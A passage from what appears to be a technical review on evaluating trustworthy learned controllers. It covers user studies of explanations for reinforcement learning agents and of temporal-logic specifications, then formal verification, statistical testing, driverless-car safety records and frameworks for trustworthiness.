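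To test whether people can identify the goal, a researcher could train one controller to reach the flag, another to stay at the bottom of the valley and a third to save fuel, then ask people which one an explanation describes. The researcher chose the rewards, so each question has a right answer. Sub-goals are less clear. "Gain height on the left" seems a reasonable description of the first part of the climb, but two annotators might disagree about when that sub-goal ends, because the controller starts pushing to the right while the car is still climbing on the left.

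Each test is also unsuitable for some explanations. An explanation that states the next action can't be judged by whether people predict that action, and one that lists the changes that would alter a decision already contains the answer to the fourth test.

Gyevnar and Towers imagine a team game in which a person plays a farmer and a learned controller moves a soldier who protects the farmer from skeletons. Without explanations, the two might stay side by side, which is safe but gets no farming done. If the person learns from an explanation that the soldier is crossing a bridge to meet a skeleton, they can move closer and keep working. Comparing the team's final score with the scores of teams that play without explanations would show whether the explanations help.

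Gyevnar and Towers therefore recommend including a group that gets no explanation. They would still ask participants how confident they are and how well they think they understand, because an explanation that leaves people sure of something false may be worse than none.

### Identifying the goal of a Ms. Pac-Man agent

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, ran the goal test with 100 people recruited online in North America and the UK. They trained four neural networks to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward:

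- eating dots
- eating energy pills, and the ghosts that the pills make edible
- surviving
- losing a life as quickly as possible

They included the last goal because people who debug controllers also need to recognise behaviour that seems irrational. Each participant answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation, choosing from the same list of goals every time. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

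| Explanation | What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Similar example | A video of the agent playing on from a similar moment in its training | 53.0% |
| Reward summary | A chart and text giving the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Action description | A sentence describing the next action | 28.7% |
| Heat map | An image highlighting what most influenced the next action | 22.5% |

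Participants did best with the video but still got nearly half the answers wrong. Because the video is a recording of behaviour, its success may show that people learn more from watching an agent than from reading about its decisions. The lead researcher helped develop the two highest-scoring methods, though the team has published its data and code. The heat map's score is not clearly worse than guessing, since 400 guesses would fairly often score that low. Gyevnar and Towers had suggested that a plain description of the next action could serve as a "no explanation" baseline, and the heat map did not beat that description.

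The reward summary's 34.9% depends largely on one goal. Participants were right 50.5% of the time about the agent trained to lose a life, but averaged only about 30% on the other three goals. That agent lost half a point for every step it stayed alive, so its predicted rewards were the only negative ones, and anyone who noticed the minus sign could pick the right goal. To tell the other three apart, participants had to work out which goal would produce rewards of a given size and frequency, and few could.

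Accuracy with the action description has a similar peak, at 46.5% for survival. However, participants chose "survive" in 36% of their answers with this explanation, so they would have got about 36% of the survival questions right even if they had ignored its content. With the heat map, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and networks disagree about which parts of the screen matter for a given goal. If so, even an accurate heat map could mislead people.

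Goal identification is a hard test for the heat map and the action description because each explains only one action. Towers and colleagues also acknowledge that they asked only four questions per method, that some participants found the instructions confusing, and that the survey did not check whether participants were still paying attention. The networks sometimes played badly at the goals they were trained for. The participants were members of the public, not the engineers who usually debug controllers.

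### Confidence and self-rated understanding

Participants said they were confident or very confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers. They were right in about 38% of those and 31% of the rest, so confidence was a weak guide to accuracy. Accuracy mostly rose with confidence when people had the video, but when they had the action description, only 21% of their 48 very confident answers were right.

Ratings of the explanations were no more reliable. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated their understanding at 3.56 with the video and 3.50 with the action description, although the video led to nearly twice as many correct answers. The reward summary got the lowest rating, 3.01, but the second-highest accuracy, so a company that chose between it and the action description by users' ratings would pick the less useful one.

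*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap with written explanations. The researchers trained a decision tree to imitate an agent in a simulated search-and-rescue mission, took the tree's path for the current state, and had a language model turn that path into prose. Twenty-nine participants predicted the agent's next move, read an explanation and predicted again. The study compared this method with three alternatives: prose the language model wrote from a sample of states and actions, the path written in a fixed template, and a human expert's explanation.

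The odds of a correct prediction (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were about 4 times as high with the new method as with no explanation, 14 times as high as with the prose based on sampled actions and 18 times as high as with the template. These ratios suggest that people predicted less accurately with either of the last two than with no explanation, though this was not one of the study's hypotheses. When a move could fit two strategies, the language model that wrote the sampled-action prose tended to describe the agent as putting rescue first. In a separate check of such cases, it explained none correctly when the agent was exploring first.

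Participants nevertheless showed no clear preference for the new method over the sampled-action prose. In interviews, some acknowledged that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but accepted it because it might fit some other agent. Participants preferred the human expert's explanations to the new method's, although both led to similar accuracy. They also could not reliably identify false statements. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers should prevent such errors rather than rely on users to catch them.

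*Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) contains some evidence on the other side. This retitled version of Wang and colleagues' study of single neurons adds a test in which 10 people used short logical rules to answer questions about robots' decisions. They did better than guessing, and satisfaction rose with accuracy. The evidence is weak because the sample is so small, and the researchers call the experiment minimal.

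### Checking a specification by reading it

Engineers often constrain robots with formulas in *signal temporal logic* (STL), which describes how quantities may change over time. For example, G[470,491](z < 1.69) means that z stays below 1.69 at every moment from 470 to 491. Supporters often call such formulas interpretable because every symbol has a precise meaning. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic is interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people.

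They then ran their own test with 62 participants, 13 of whom knew formal methods well. Each participant saw 30 layouts of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, each with a specification limiting how the blue team could move. For each layout, participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win. They could answer yes, no because some permitted plan loses, or no because no plan can obey the specification.

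The average score was 45%. Random guessing would give 33%, but half the specifications were valid, so always answering "yes" would have scored about 50%. Participants did lean towards "yes", which is the more dangerous way to be wrong when checking a robot. When a permitted plan could lose, they were wrong more often than right, perhaps because they stopped looking once they had found a plan that won.

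Siu and colleagues presented the specifications as formulas, as indented English or as decision trees. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English. The number of symbols and the depth of nesting had no significant effect either. Size may still matter, because the specifications were all fairly short (17 to 49 symbols) and there was a slight trend towards more errors on the more complex ones. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were very confident, and about equally so when they were wrong.

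The task is much harder than predicting one action, because participants must consider every permitted plan. It resembles asking whether the MountainCar rule still works with its constants deleted, which is difficult to answer from the rule alone. A computer could replace people in this kind of checking only if it had a precise statement of what counts as success. Here, winning the game stands in for wishes that people often can't state precisely, such as that a robot should be careful around cyclists.

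In *STL*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to help people by making them work through examples. Some of the 55 participants had to draw three winning routes before they could call a specification valid, or one losing route before they could call it invalid. Some of these participants also got automatic feedback on whether their routes obeyed the specification. The question now had two possible answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

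| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Read the specification only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, but with around 15 people per group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. About a third of the routes that people drew without feedback broke the specification. One participant took a better approach, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and looking for ways it could lose within the rules. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or having software find routes that only just obey the specification and show them to the reviewer.

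### How well people read decision trees

Kohler and colleagues reported that their proxies, running time and file size, lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies. One of the best known is *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2019). Fifteen people used a decision tree, a list of rules and a neural network to work out what CartPole policies would do in five states. The researchers simplified the network's weights to make the arithmetic manageable, but participants still took longer with the network and rated it less interpretable and usable than the tree or the list. When they saw the full network afterwards, they said they would have given up.

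This supports the common opinion that small trees are easier to use than networks. But the study's hypotheses were about ratings and time, not whether the answers were right. It also compared very different forms of controller, so it does not show that a proxy can rank two trees, or a tree and a linear rule.

*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) measured how accurately 231 participants predicted an agent's actions. They did significantly better with a decision tree than with either of two versions of a written description, yet they rated one of the written versions as more useful than the tree. Here too, people's ratings did not reliably show which format helped them most. The result is also evidence against assuming that an explanation in ordinary language is easier to use than a diagram.

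Qian and colleagues included a larger reading test in *ReShap*. Fifty people worked out which action a Ms. Pac-Man tree would take in four states, then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The researchers also timed the answers. As in Qian and Zhao's earlier study of 30 people, the tree's inputs were meaningless, so the test can show that people can follow a branching diagram, but not that they understand how the agent plays.

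There is also some doubt about which tree they read. The paper refers to a printed tree, cut to three levels for legibility, but its fidelity and return figures come from the full tree. The four questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands. The printed tree starts by checking whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, and its other thresholds are similarly small. The values in the questions look much more like those in the tree from Qian and Zhao's study, which had a threshold of 14,173.283 for feature 12.

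Qian and colleagues conclude that their method preserves human comprehension and trust. But every participant in the reading test used the same tree, and no group had a different explanation or none at all, so the test can't show whether the tree improved anything. The trust ratings are hard to interpret because, as Miller noted, a good explanation should lower trust in a bad controller. A more informative study would include a tree that plays badly and check whether people trust it less.

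### Whether a computed number can stand in for people

People who favour measures of form can reply that tests on people are too expensive to use routinely. Towers and colleagues paid 100 participants £5 each to compare four explanations, or £125 per explanation. At that rate, testing the roughly 40,000 policies that Kohler and colleagues trained would cost £5 million in payments alone. Researchers who want to search thousands of candidate controllers for a readable one need a measure that a computer can calculate.

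They can add that results depend on who takes part. Peters and Carman, in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, cite psychological research that found differences between the explanations people give in Western and non-Western countries, and argue that explainable AI research overlooks them. Experience and time matter too. An operator with ten seconds to respond to an alarm needs a different explanation from an engineer with a week to investigate it. A byte count can't reflect these differences because it is the same for every user.

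This variation makes experiments harder to repeat, but it is not simply measurement error. If engineers can follow a controller and operators can't, a single score that ignores the difference leaves out something a buyer needs to know. The cost of testing people is the better argument for proxies, and Doshi-Velez and Kim largely accept it, provided someone has first checked the proxy against results from people.

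That check has covered very little so far. Operation counts correctly predict that people will work faster with a small tree than with a network. They plausibly also indicate how easily someone can predict one action, since they measure something close to that. The evidence is less favorable for harder tasks. Siu and colleagues found no clear effect of length or nesting on whether people could check a specification. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the prose helped people much more than the template, though both stated the same decision path, so the content alone did not determine how well people could use it.

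Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a large experiment that could settle the matter. Researchers would fill in a table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and people's performance in the cells. They could then look for properties of the methods and tasks that predict success. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect the experiment to be expensive because each cell needs a real application.

A smaller version could cover only controllers. Researchers would take a few dozen that perform equally well but differ in form and size, compute the proxies, and publish their predictions in advance. Members of the intended audience would then predict actions, find changes that alter an action, and judge whether an edit would stop the controller from working. Other participants would get a placebo explanation or none. If a proxy predicted the results for new controllers and new participants, it could reasonably replace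 tests on people for those tasks and that audience.

The most useful comparisons would be between controllers that score the same on the proxies. One such pair is the original MountainCar rule and the same rule rewritten with the inputs p = x + 10v and q = x − 10v. If people can predict the effect of an edit equally well with either version, meaningless inputs matter less than critics suppose. If they do much worse with p and q, operation counts and file sizes leave out something important. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a drop from 70% correct to 60% would take about 350 people per version, each answering one question. Researchers could recruit that many people online, but probably not among the engineers who would have to maintain such a controller.

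## The view that trustworthiness is demonstrated behaviour

Someone can fully understand a controller, such as "always push right" in MountainCar, and still have good reason not to use it. Many control engineers therefore judge a controller by evidence that the closed loop meets its specification, whether or not anyone understands how the controller works.

The main argument for this view is that controllers do harm through their behaviour, so evidence about behaviour is more direct than evidence about people's understanding of them. Reading a controller is also an unreliable way to check it. Participants in Siu and colleagues' study misjudged many specifications, and Bastani and colleagues needed a solver to find the fault in their small Pong tree. ISO/IEC's definition of trustworthiness fits this view because it requires verification but not understanding.

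Evidence about behaviour comes from proofs and tests. Proofs can cover infinitely many runs of a mathematical model of the system, while tests can use the real system but cover only the runs that someone tried.

### Three kinds of proof

A *Lyapunov function* proves stability. It gives every state s a number V(s), which is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, a little like the height of a ball in a bowl. If every step of the closed loop lowers this number, so that

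V(f(s, π(s))) < V(s)

for every s except the target, then the system settles at the target, given some technical conditions such as that V is continuous.

If a drone's height is off by e metres and the error grows by 10% per step without correction, a controller that removes 0.6e at each step leaves an error of 1.1e − 0.6e = 0.5e. With V(e) = e², each step cuts V to a quarter, so the error shrinks towards zero from any starting value. The proof relies on a model of how the error grows, but the model need not be exact, because the error would still shrink at any growth rate below 60% per step. At 70%, the next error would be 1.1e and the drone would drift away.

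A *barrier function* proves that the system stays in a safe set. It is a function h(s) that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside, and the proof has to establish that the controller never lets h fall below zero. Suppose a vehicle is heading for an obstacle d metres away at v metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 4 metres per second every second. It needs v²/8 metres to stop, so a suitable function is

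h = d − v²/8

At 8 metres per second and 10 metres from the obstacle, h is 2 and the vehicle can stop in time. At 10 metres per second and the same distance, h is −2.5 and braking can no longer prevent a crash. If the controller brakes fully as soon as h reaches zero, the distance left and the distance needed shrink at the same rate, so h stays at zero and the vehicle stops right at the obstacle. A real design would add a margin. The rest of the controller can be a network of any size, because engineers can put the braking rule in a separate *safety filter* that overrides it. The proof assumes that the braking strength in the model is no greater than the vehicle's actual braking strength.

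*Reachable-set computation* works out every state the system could be in at each step. If the drone's error starts between 0.8 and 1.0, it lies between 0.4 and 0.5 after one step and between 0.2 and 0.25 after two. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, no run from that starting range can reach one during the steps covered.

With a neural controller, software usually can't compute the exact set, so it computes a larger one that is certain to contain it. The excess can grow quickly. Suppose a crude tool treats 1.1e and 0.6e as independent, although both depend on the same e. It subtracts a value between 0.48 and 0.60 from a value between 0.88 and 1.10, and gets a range of 0.28 to 0.62 instead of 0.4 to 0.5. After ten steps its range is about 40 metres wide, while the true range is about 0.0002 metres, so the tool can't prove that the drone is safe, even though it is. Better tools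 track how quantities depend on one another, and split the starting range into smaller pieces.

All three methods need a model, but the model doesn't have to be exact. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) divide it into a known part and an uncertain part that a learner can estimate from data. Robust control, an established branch of control theory, gives guarantees that hold for every possible uncertain part within a stated bound. Reachable-set tools can do the same by widening the set at each step, but their proofs usually stop at a fixed time, whereas a Lyapunov or barrier function can cover an unlimited run. Brunke and colleagues also assume that the controller receives measurements of the state, possibly noisy, and don't address how to estimate the state. This is a large assumption for a vehicle that steers by camera.

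### Levels of guarantee

Some methods aim for less than certainty. Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels of safety, using a function c that is zero or negative when the system obeys a rule. For the rule "stay at least half a metre from obstacles", c is 0.5 minus the distance in metres.

| Level | Guarantee | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| III | The system never breaks the rule | c ≤ 0 at every step |
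| II | At each step, the system obeys the rule with at least a set probability | Pr(c ≤ 0) ≥ p |
| I | The method discourages breaches | c ≤ ε, with a penalty when ε is above zero |

The probability in the Level II formula applies to each step, so the guarantee for a whole run can be weaker than it looks. If p is 0.99 and breaches at different steps are independent, a 50-step run has no breaches only about 61% of the time. A buyer should ask whether a quoted probability applies to a step or to a whole run.

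Some Level I methods instead limit the expected total of c over a run. Taken literally, this lets a wide margin at one moment offset a collision at another. A robot that spends four steps 2 metres from an obstacle and then hits it has a total of 4 × (−1.5) + 0.5 = −5.5, which is below a limit of zero. Designers can avoid this by counting only the breaches, but a limit on the average across runs still permits an occasional very bad run.

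The same machine may need several levels at once. Brunke and colleagues give the example of a hard limit on the controller's commands combined with a soft limit on the states the robot visits.

### Scoring a run

Siu and colleagues' participants found signal temporal logic very hard to read, but it is much easier for software to check. Software can also compute a *robustness score*, the margin by which a run meets or breaks a requirement. Suppose a robot must always stay at least 0.5 metres from an obstacle, and its distances over six steps are as follows.

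| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Margin over 0.5 m | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

"Always" takes the smallest margin, so the score is 0.1. If the distance at step 4 had been 0.4 metres, the score would have been −0.1 and the run would have failed. "Eventually" takes the largest margin. If the robot must also get back to at least 1.2 metres at some point in the last two steps, the margins are −0.4 and 0.3, so that requirement scores 0.3. "And" takes the smaller of the two scores, so the requirements together score 0.1.

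The score shows near misses that a pass-or-fail result would hide. Software can also search for failures by changing the starting conditions to lower the score.

It needs care when a requirement combines different quantities. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, trained six policies to push a bowl of fake fruit across a table with a robot arm. They wanted the arm to stay off the table, so they required that whenever the contact sensor read above 100, the arm's height z had to be above 0.25. At each moment the score is the larger of

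100 − contact and z − 0.25

The sensor read about 20 when the arm touched nothing, so runs in which it never touched the bowl scored about 80. Runs with contact scored close to zero, because the height then determined the score. The policy with the most scores near 80 also missed the bowl most often. Its high scores were correct for this requirement, which didn't include moving the bowl.

### What failure-free runs prove

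Suppose the MountainCar rule reaches the flag in 100 test runs out of 100. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

which falls to 5% when p is 2.95%. An engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%. For n clean runs the limit is roughly 3/n, so a limit of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean runs. A single failure in the original hundred would raise the limit to about 4.7%.

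The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that their conditions match those in which the controller will work. A hundred runs from x = −0.5 would provide no more evidence than one, because nothing in MountainCar is random after the start. If the rule failed from 1% of starting positions, a hundred random starts would have a 37% chance of including none of those positions.

For rare harms, the amount of testing required becomes very large. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to US road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). At a rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a 2018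 rate of 1.13 deaths per 100 million miles, which would lower the requirement without a death slightly, to 265 million miles.

Robotics laboratories work with far smaller samples. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two policies on flipping and serving a pancake. The first succeeded in 15 of 18 runs (83%) and the second in 11 of 17 (65%), but they estimate an 11% probability that the second policy is better. They recommend reporting the number of runs as well as the percentage, since the same percentages from ten times as many runs would leave little doubt that the first policy is better.

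Simulation can reduce the number of encounters needed to study rare events. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in one encounter out of 10,000, and crashes happen only after such a move. A simulator can make drivers cut in during one encounter out of ten, which is 1,000 times the real rate, and then count each crash as a thousandth of a crash. If 10,000 simulated encounters produce 50 crashes, the estimated rate is five per million encounters. Ordinary simulation would need about 200,000 encounters to produce one crash.

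The estimate depends on how accurately the simulator models real traffic. If drivers cut in five times as often as the engineers assumed, the true crash rate is also five times as high. The search also can't find failures that the simulator can't produce. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a test of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, over about 6,000 simulated episodes. The system crashed about four times per 1,000 miles, more than 2,000 times the average human rate. However, the simulator gave it perfect information about traffic lights and surrounding objects, so the test left out any crash that begins with a car failing to detect something. A low crash rate under those conditions would have been much weaker evidence of safety than this high rate is of danger.

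### How far proof reaches for neural controllers

An annual competition tests what software can prove about closed loops with neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which four tools attempted 12 problems. The table shows how long three of the tools took to prove the requirement for some of the problems.

| System | State variables | Requirement | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
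|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 6 | Keep a safe distance for 5 s after the leader slows | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum | 4 | Stay within set limits for 1 s | no proof | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor (four-rotor drone) | 12 | Settle at a set height within 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Obey a speed limit for 40 s | no proof | no result listed | no proof |

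The most impressive success is the quadrotor, whose controller has three hidden layers of 64 neurons. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting range into 1,024 pieces to prove the result. The proof covers a range of starting positions and velocities, but only for a drone that starts exactly level and not rotating. JuliaReach could prove the result only for a starting range a hundred times narrower in each of six variables.

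CORA is listed as having verified the CartPole problem, but only after its developers cut the range of each of the four state variables to 40% of its original width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original set of starting states. For the docking spacecraft, CORA's simulations looked stable, but its computed set grew out of control, much as the crude tool's range did for the drone. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the lack of a proof to the nonlinear speed limit, which depends on the distance to the other spacecraft.

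Finding that a requirement fails is also useful. All three tools in the table found a run in which a simulated airplane leaves its permitted range, each in seven seconds or less. An engineer can replay such a run to look for the cause, which isn't possible when a tool gives no answer.

All the networks in the competition are small, with at most about 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. Software can analyse some much larger networks in isolation, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the sister competition for that task. In a closed loop, however, the error in each computed set carries into the next step, and the system's physics adds more error.

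Verification tools have improved more in speed than in what they can prove or disprove. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) describes some tools as up to ten times faster than in the previous year, and JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes in 2025 to 14 in 2026. But the returning tools proved and disproved essentially the same requirements in 2026 as in 2025. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists scale as a continuing challenge, along with the limited range of properties that tools can express and the difficulty of building correct models of the environment.

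Engineers can train a controller in a way that makes proofs about it easier. One competition problem has two controllers that steer a robot around an obstacle. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced the first. For the second, the learner updated the weights using sets of nearby states instead of single points, which made the controller less sensitive to small changes. The verification tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. Another tool, JuliaReach, could verify only the second.

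Researchers also train the certificates. In a common method, a second neural network learns the Lyapunov or barrier function, and a solver searches for states in which the required inequality fails. Researchers add those states to the training data and repeat the process until the solver proves that none remain in the chosen region. Nobody needs to interpret either network, because the guarantee comes from the final check. This is probably the clearest example of what supporters of this view have in mind.

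### The safety record of driverless cars

No current tool can prove that a driverless car is safe in city traffic, so the main evidence is its driving record. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes its crash rates alongside a benchmark for human drivers. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
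|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The comparison group is everyone who drives passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to the police. It counts its own crashes regardless of fault. The rates imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death for Waymo, compared with about 58 at the benchmark rate, a gap too large for chance to plausibly explain.

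Deaths alone are harder to compare. At the 2018 national rate, people driving the same distance would have caused about three deaths, which is too few for a firm comparison unless Waymo had none. Waymo's table combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't answer Kalra and Paddock's question, even though the fleet has now driven roughly the distance they calculated.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and counts only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, of which there were 64. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) puts the rates at 1.28 per million miles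 for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

Several other comparisons also favour Waymo. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), an earlier study found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The estimate has barely changed since then, although the distance has grown 38-fold. Waymo also does better than people driving newer cars. An insurance study in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) compared 25.3 million Waymo miles with people driving recent models with modern driver assistance, and Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. Waymo collaborated on that study, so it isn't independent, but its data come from insurance claims rather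 than crash reports.

This is good evidence that the service has injured fewer people than human drivers would have over the same distance. It is much weaker evidence about the controller alone, because the result also depends on the sensors, the maps, the maintenance of the cars and the company's choice of where to operate. None of the cities gets much snow, and the benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day. The cars also ran many versions of the software over the period. Waymo decides whether a release is safe enough before deploying it, through a separate safety case, and uses the record afterwards to check that process.

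### When the evidence no longer applies

A system with a correct safety proof can still crash if the model used in the proof was wrong. Suppose the road is wet and the vehicle with the barrier function can slow by only 3 metres per second every second, instead of the 4 assumed in the proof. At 8 metres per second it starts braking 8 metres from the obstacle, but it now needs 10.7 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 4 metres per second. In a less obvious case from the competition, three tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its requirement when it updates its push every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, used the same network and physics but modelled the controller as acting continuously, and found a run that breaks the requirement.

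Engineers can prove the result for a range of models. Assuming a braking strength of 3 instead of 4 gives h = d − v²/6, which is safe on both dry and wet roads but makes the vehicle brake earlier than it usually needs to. They can also measure the braking strength during use and slow the vehicle if the strength falls below the assumed value. These methods work well for quantities like braking strength but less well for people, whose responses are harder to bound. In one competition problem, an aircraft's pilot follows a neural network's advice to climb or descend. For an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, CORA proves that the aircraft avoids a near miss if the pilot always responds with the middle of the permitted accelerations, but not if the pilot always chooses the worst one.

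Test results have a similar problem, because conditions can change after the test. One of Kress-Gazit and colleagues' shirt-folding policies succeeded in 13 of 20 runs. After someone reorganised the laboratory, it failed in all eight runs from the same starting positions. If its success rate had still been 65%, the probability of eight failures in a row would have been about 1 in 4,400. The researchers don't identify what had changed. They noticed the drop because they had recorded the starting positions and could repeat them. This is a good reason to keep a fixed set of tests and rerun it whenever a robot moves. Rerunning the tests can show that old results no longer apply, but only after the policy has started to fail.

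Evidence about a network's behaviour doesn't automatically apply after retraining, because the weights have changed. This is a minor problem for a small controller. If engineers retrain the quadrotor's network, they can run CORA again, and the earlier proof took 33 seconds. Road evidence takes longer to replace. In the four cities for which both figures are available, Waymo's fleet covered about 92 million miles in the first half of 2026, or 15 million a month. A month's driving would produce about 10 injury crashes at Waymo's recent rate and about 58 at the benchmark rate, so one month is enough to detect a large rise. Collecting 275 million miles without a death would take a year and a half, and the software would almost certainly change in that time. A company can argue that a small update leaves most of the old evidence valid, but it needs some reason to think that a small change in the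 code has only a small effect on behaviour. Outsiders have difficulty checking any of this. IIHS notes that Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and other companies don't, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates.

The hardest problem is a requirement that nobody wrote down. Three of the researchers in Kress-Gazit's team watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, put the cup on the table and tip it over. Two called the run a failure and one called it a success, because the criteria didn't mention the cup. Another test compared two policies for placing an energy bar on a tray, and collisions with other objects didn't count as failures. The policies succeeded in 13 and 14 runs out of 20. When the first policy failed, the robot had usually failed to grasp the bar or dropped it. With the second, the robot always picked up the bar but sometimes put it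 in the wrong place. Someone working next to the robot might care a great deal about that difference, which the success rates don't show.

Supporters of this view can answer that people discover missing requirements by watching the system and can then add them. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend detailed checklists and written descriptions of failures for this reason. Records of harm also help, because a count of injuries includes those from causes no engineer foresaw. But a record includes only the kinds of harm someone decided to count. If a driverless car blocks an ambulance without touching it, the crash rate does not include the incident, even if the patient dies because of the delay.

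## The view that trustworthiness is a profile of evidence judged by institutions

Waymo's crash record is good evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers would. It doesn't show whether the company protects the footage from the cars' cameras, whether an investigator could reconstruct a crash, or whether a passenger would know why the car had stopped. Some researchers and regulators therefore treat trustworthiness as a profile, with a separate entry for each quality that matters to the people affected. The entries depend on the kind of system, such as a taxi or a vacuum cleaner, and on whose concerns are being considered, such as a passenger's or an investigator's.

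The evidence also has to convince someone with the authority to approve or reject the system. Almost no airline passenger could assess an autopilot, so passengers rely on an agency that can demand test results, question the engineers and ground an aircraft. Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems* that someone's trust in a system depends partly on whether they trust the organisations responsible for it.

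### Two pillars and nine characteristics

Máté and colleagues reviewed 128 works to find out whether researchers agree on what makes an autonomous system trustworthy. They found 112 through a manual search and picked out the other 16 from 343 database records with the help of a language model. Nearly all the frameworks in these works include reliability and safety, and many researchers also stress transparency and security, but they agree on little else. The lists range from five characteristics to more than 40, and those written for autonomous systems tend to be too abstract to measure.

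Máté and colleagues trace the differences to four causes:

- Researchers mean different things by "autonomous system", from a simple automated controller to a complex learning agent.
- They worry about different aspects of autonomy, such as handing over responsibility, reduced monitoring, opacity, or behaviour that changes as the system learns.
- They write for different people, including users, engineers and regulators.
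- They have different uses in mind, and a surgical robot needs checks that a less critical machine does not.

Much of the variation between the lists reflects their different purposes rather than disagreement, since a list for a surgical robot ought to differ from one for a lawnmower. The variation becomes a problem when someone merges the lists without noticing what each was for.

The paper proposes a common core with two pillars. *Ability* means that the system dependably does what people intend it to do. *Assessability* means that stakeholders can evaluate this and have good grounds for their confidence. Máté and colleagues matched 20 selected works to the pillars and found elements of both in 17. They did the matching themselves and don't claim it proves that the field agrees. They leave out benevolence and integrity, prominent in theories of trust between people, because a machine can't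 intend good or be honest as a person can.

To make the pillars measurable, they borrow characteristics from NIST's framework and split up the compound ones.

| Pillar | Characteristic | Meaning | Example of a metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Validity | It does the intended job | Share of conditions tested |
| Ability | Reliability | It keeps doing the job | Average time between failures |
| Ability | Safety | It causes no catastrophe | Safety level under an industrial standard |
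| Ability | Security | It keeps data and functions protected and available | Success rate of attacks |
| Ability | Resilience | It stays dependable when conditions change | Time to recover |
| Assessability | Transparency | People can get information about it | Level under the standard IEEE 7001 |
| Assessability | Explainability | Methods exist that clarify its behaviour | Fidelity of the explanations |
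| Assessability | Interpretability | People can derive meaning from its behaviour | Accuracy of users' predictions |
| Assessability | Accountability | Someone can trace events to a responsible person | Completeness of the audit trail |

On this view, interpretability and explainability are therefore parts of trustworthiness, as they are for NIST, and are meant to help people judge the ability pillar. This kind of interpretability has little to do with whether people can read the controller. A large network scores higher on interpretability than the nine-number MountainCar rule if users can predict the network's behaviour more accurately.

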